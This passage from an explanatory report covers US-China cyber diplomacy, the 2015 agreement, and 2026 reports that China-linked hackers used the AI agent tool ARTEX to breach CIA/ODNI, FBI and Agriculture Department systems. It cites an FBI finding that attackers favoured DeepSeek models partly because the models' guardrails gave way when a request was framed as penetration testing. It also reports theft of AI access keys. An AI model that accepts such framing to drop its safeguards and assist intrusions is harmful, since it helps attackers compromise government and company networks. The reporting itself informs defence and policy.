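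FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. It thought the remaining groups had become more focused and were still successful, so some of the decline may have reflected better-hidden attacks. Attacks on companies also continued. In October 2015, CrowdStrike said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the agreement.

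The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, the Justice Department charged two men with a hacking campaign against technology companies, carried out in association with the Ministry of State Security.

The 2015 case gives some support to both sides. Beijing seems to have reduced one kind of hacking for a time, which suggests that pressure and negotiation can sometimes affect what it does. But Washington had threatened a specific penalty over a specific kind of theft, and private companies could see much of that theft on their customers' networks. The 2026 channel came with no comparable promise that a penalty could enforce.

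### ARTEX and the CIA and FBI breaches

On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials thought China-linked hackers had probably used ARTEX to breach three government systems. The CIA and other spy agencies use one of them to analyze intelligence. Police across the country use another, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, to look up records. The third is at the Agriculture Department.

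IANS reported that officials had become "more confident" that the hackers were affiliated with China. The Times also reported that it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they went beyond opportunistic probing. The targets would make sense for a state intelligence service, but an agent that tries thousands of systems will sometimes get into an important one by luck.

The CIA system, which the agency shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), was unclassified. A source told Starks (2026), for *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the hack involved no classified networks or information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, also cites a person who said that classified systems were unaffected, and Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026)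 quotes officials from both agencies to the same effect. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries a headline about "classified CIA, FBI systems," but the Reuters text below it calls the networks only "sensitive."

Those assurances concern only the intelligence system. It gathers news, satellite images and commercial data, which aren't secret in themselves. But Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder who saw what analysts were searching for would learn about American priorities and blind spots. The breach could therefore be valuable to China even if it exposed no classified files.

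The press accounts also don't identify the AI model behind these breaches. ARTEX has no model of its own. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and a tool like ARTEX to the body and wheels. A hacker can connect ARTEX to DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, or to American models such as Claude and GPT.

DeepSeek is still the best guess. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that an FBI alert of November 13 found DeepSeek's Flash models dominated in attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, their fairly low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing." The American government thus supports both of the main explanations for DeepSeek's popularity, price and weak safeguards.

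But a pattern across many hackers doesn't show which models one group used. In the campaign CrowdStrike described, the hackers used a second commercial model alongside DeepSeek. Greig also reports that Amazon found ARTEX users stealing access keys for AI models and using them to pay for further thefts, so the hackers may not have been limited to cheap models.

Neither government publicly treated the breaches as a matter for the new channel. By the evening of December 4, the agencies had not publicly said who was responsible. CISA had warned on November 30 that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools like ARTEX, some at federal agencies, but it named no victims and blamed no country. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the news was "a call to action," according to AsiaOne, and urged the administration to rebuild CISA after deep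 job cuts.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposed using cybersecurity issues "to smear China" and called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. Washington could test this offer by asking which targets Beijing would put off limits. The reported breaches broke no known promise. Even the 2015 agreement would have allowed China to spy on the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

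Beijing might have more influence over ARTEX itself. Li Puhua, the Chinese engineer who released it, denied responsibility for its misuse and removed the code in October, but the FBI says copies, modified versions and a commercial version still circulate. Police could go after people who sell the tool to criminals, but they could not recall the free copies, just as DeepSeek could not recall its weights.

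### How to tell whether an agreement works

The channel would be the easiest part to judge. The governments could announce who answers it, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and then hold a joint exercise. A better sign would be one country warning the other about a real accident before the victim worked out what had happened. Officials might keep such a warning secret, but the company involved could later publish a timeline, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

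Cooperation against freelance hackers would also leave evidence. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies could publish how many hackers' accounts they close, with enough technical detail for outsiders to recognize some of the attacks. Arrests alone would be weaker evidence. In December 2015, Xinhua said the theft from the Office of Personnel Management had turned out to be a criminal case rather than a state operation, which allowed Beijing to cooperate without accepting blame.

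Investigators would find it hardest to tell whether the Chinese state was hacking less. A fall in detected attacks could mean that its hackers had become stealthier, particularly if they gave up tools like ARTEX. Joe Lin, whose company Twenty develops offensive hacking tools, says that tools like ARTEX are faster but less stealthy (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Investigators should therefore count attacks by the date they began and revise the figures as they discover older attacks.

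They should also compare attacks on the targets an agreement protects with attacks on other targets. Suppose an agreement put hospitals and power grids off limits, and security companies had been detecting 100 attacks a year on them and another 100 on government ministries. If attacks on ministries then fell to 90, a similar fall at the protected targets might have nothing to do with the agreement. But if attacks on the protected targets fell to 40, about 50 fewer than the general trend would predict, the agreement would be a much more plausible cause. FireEye's overall total for 2013 to 2016 couldn't be used in this way to separate the effect of Xi's promise from that of his military reorganization.
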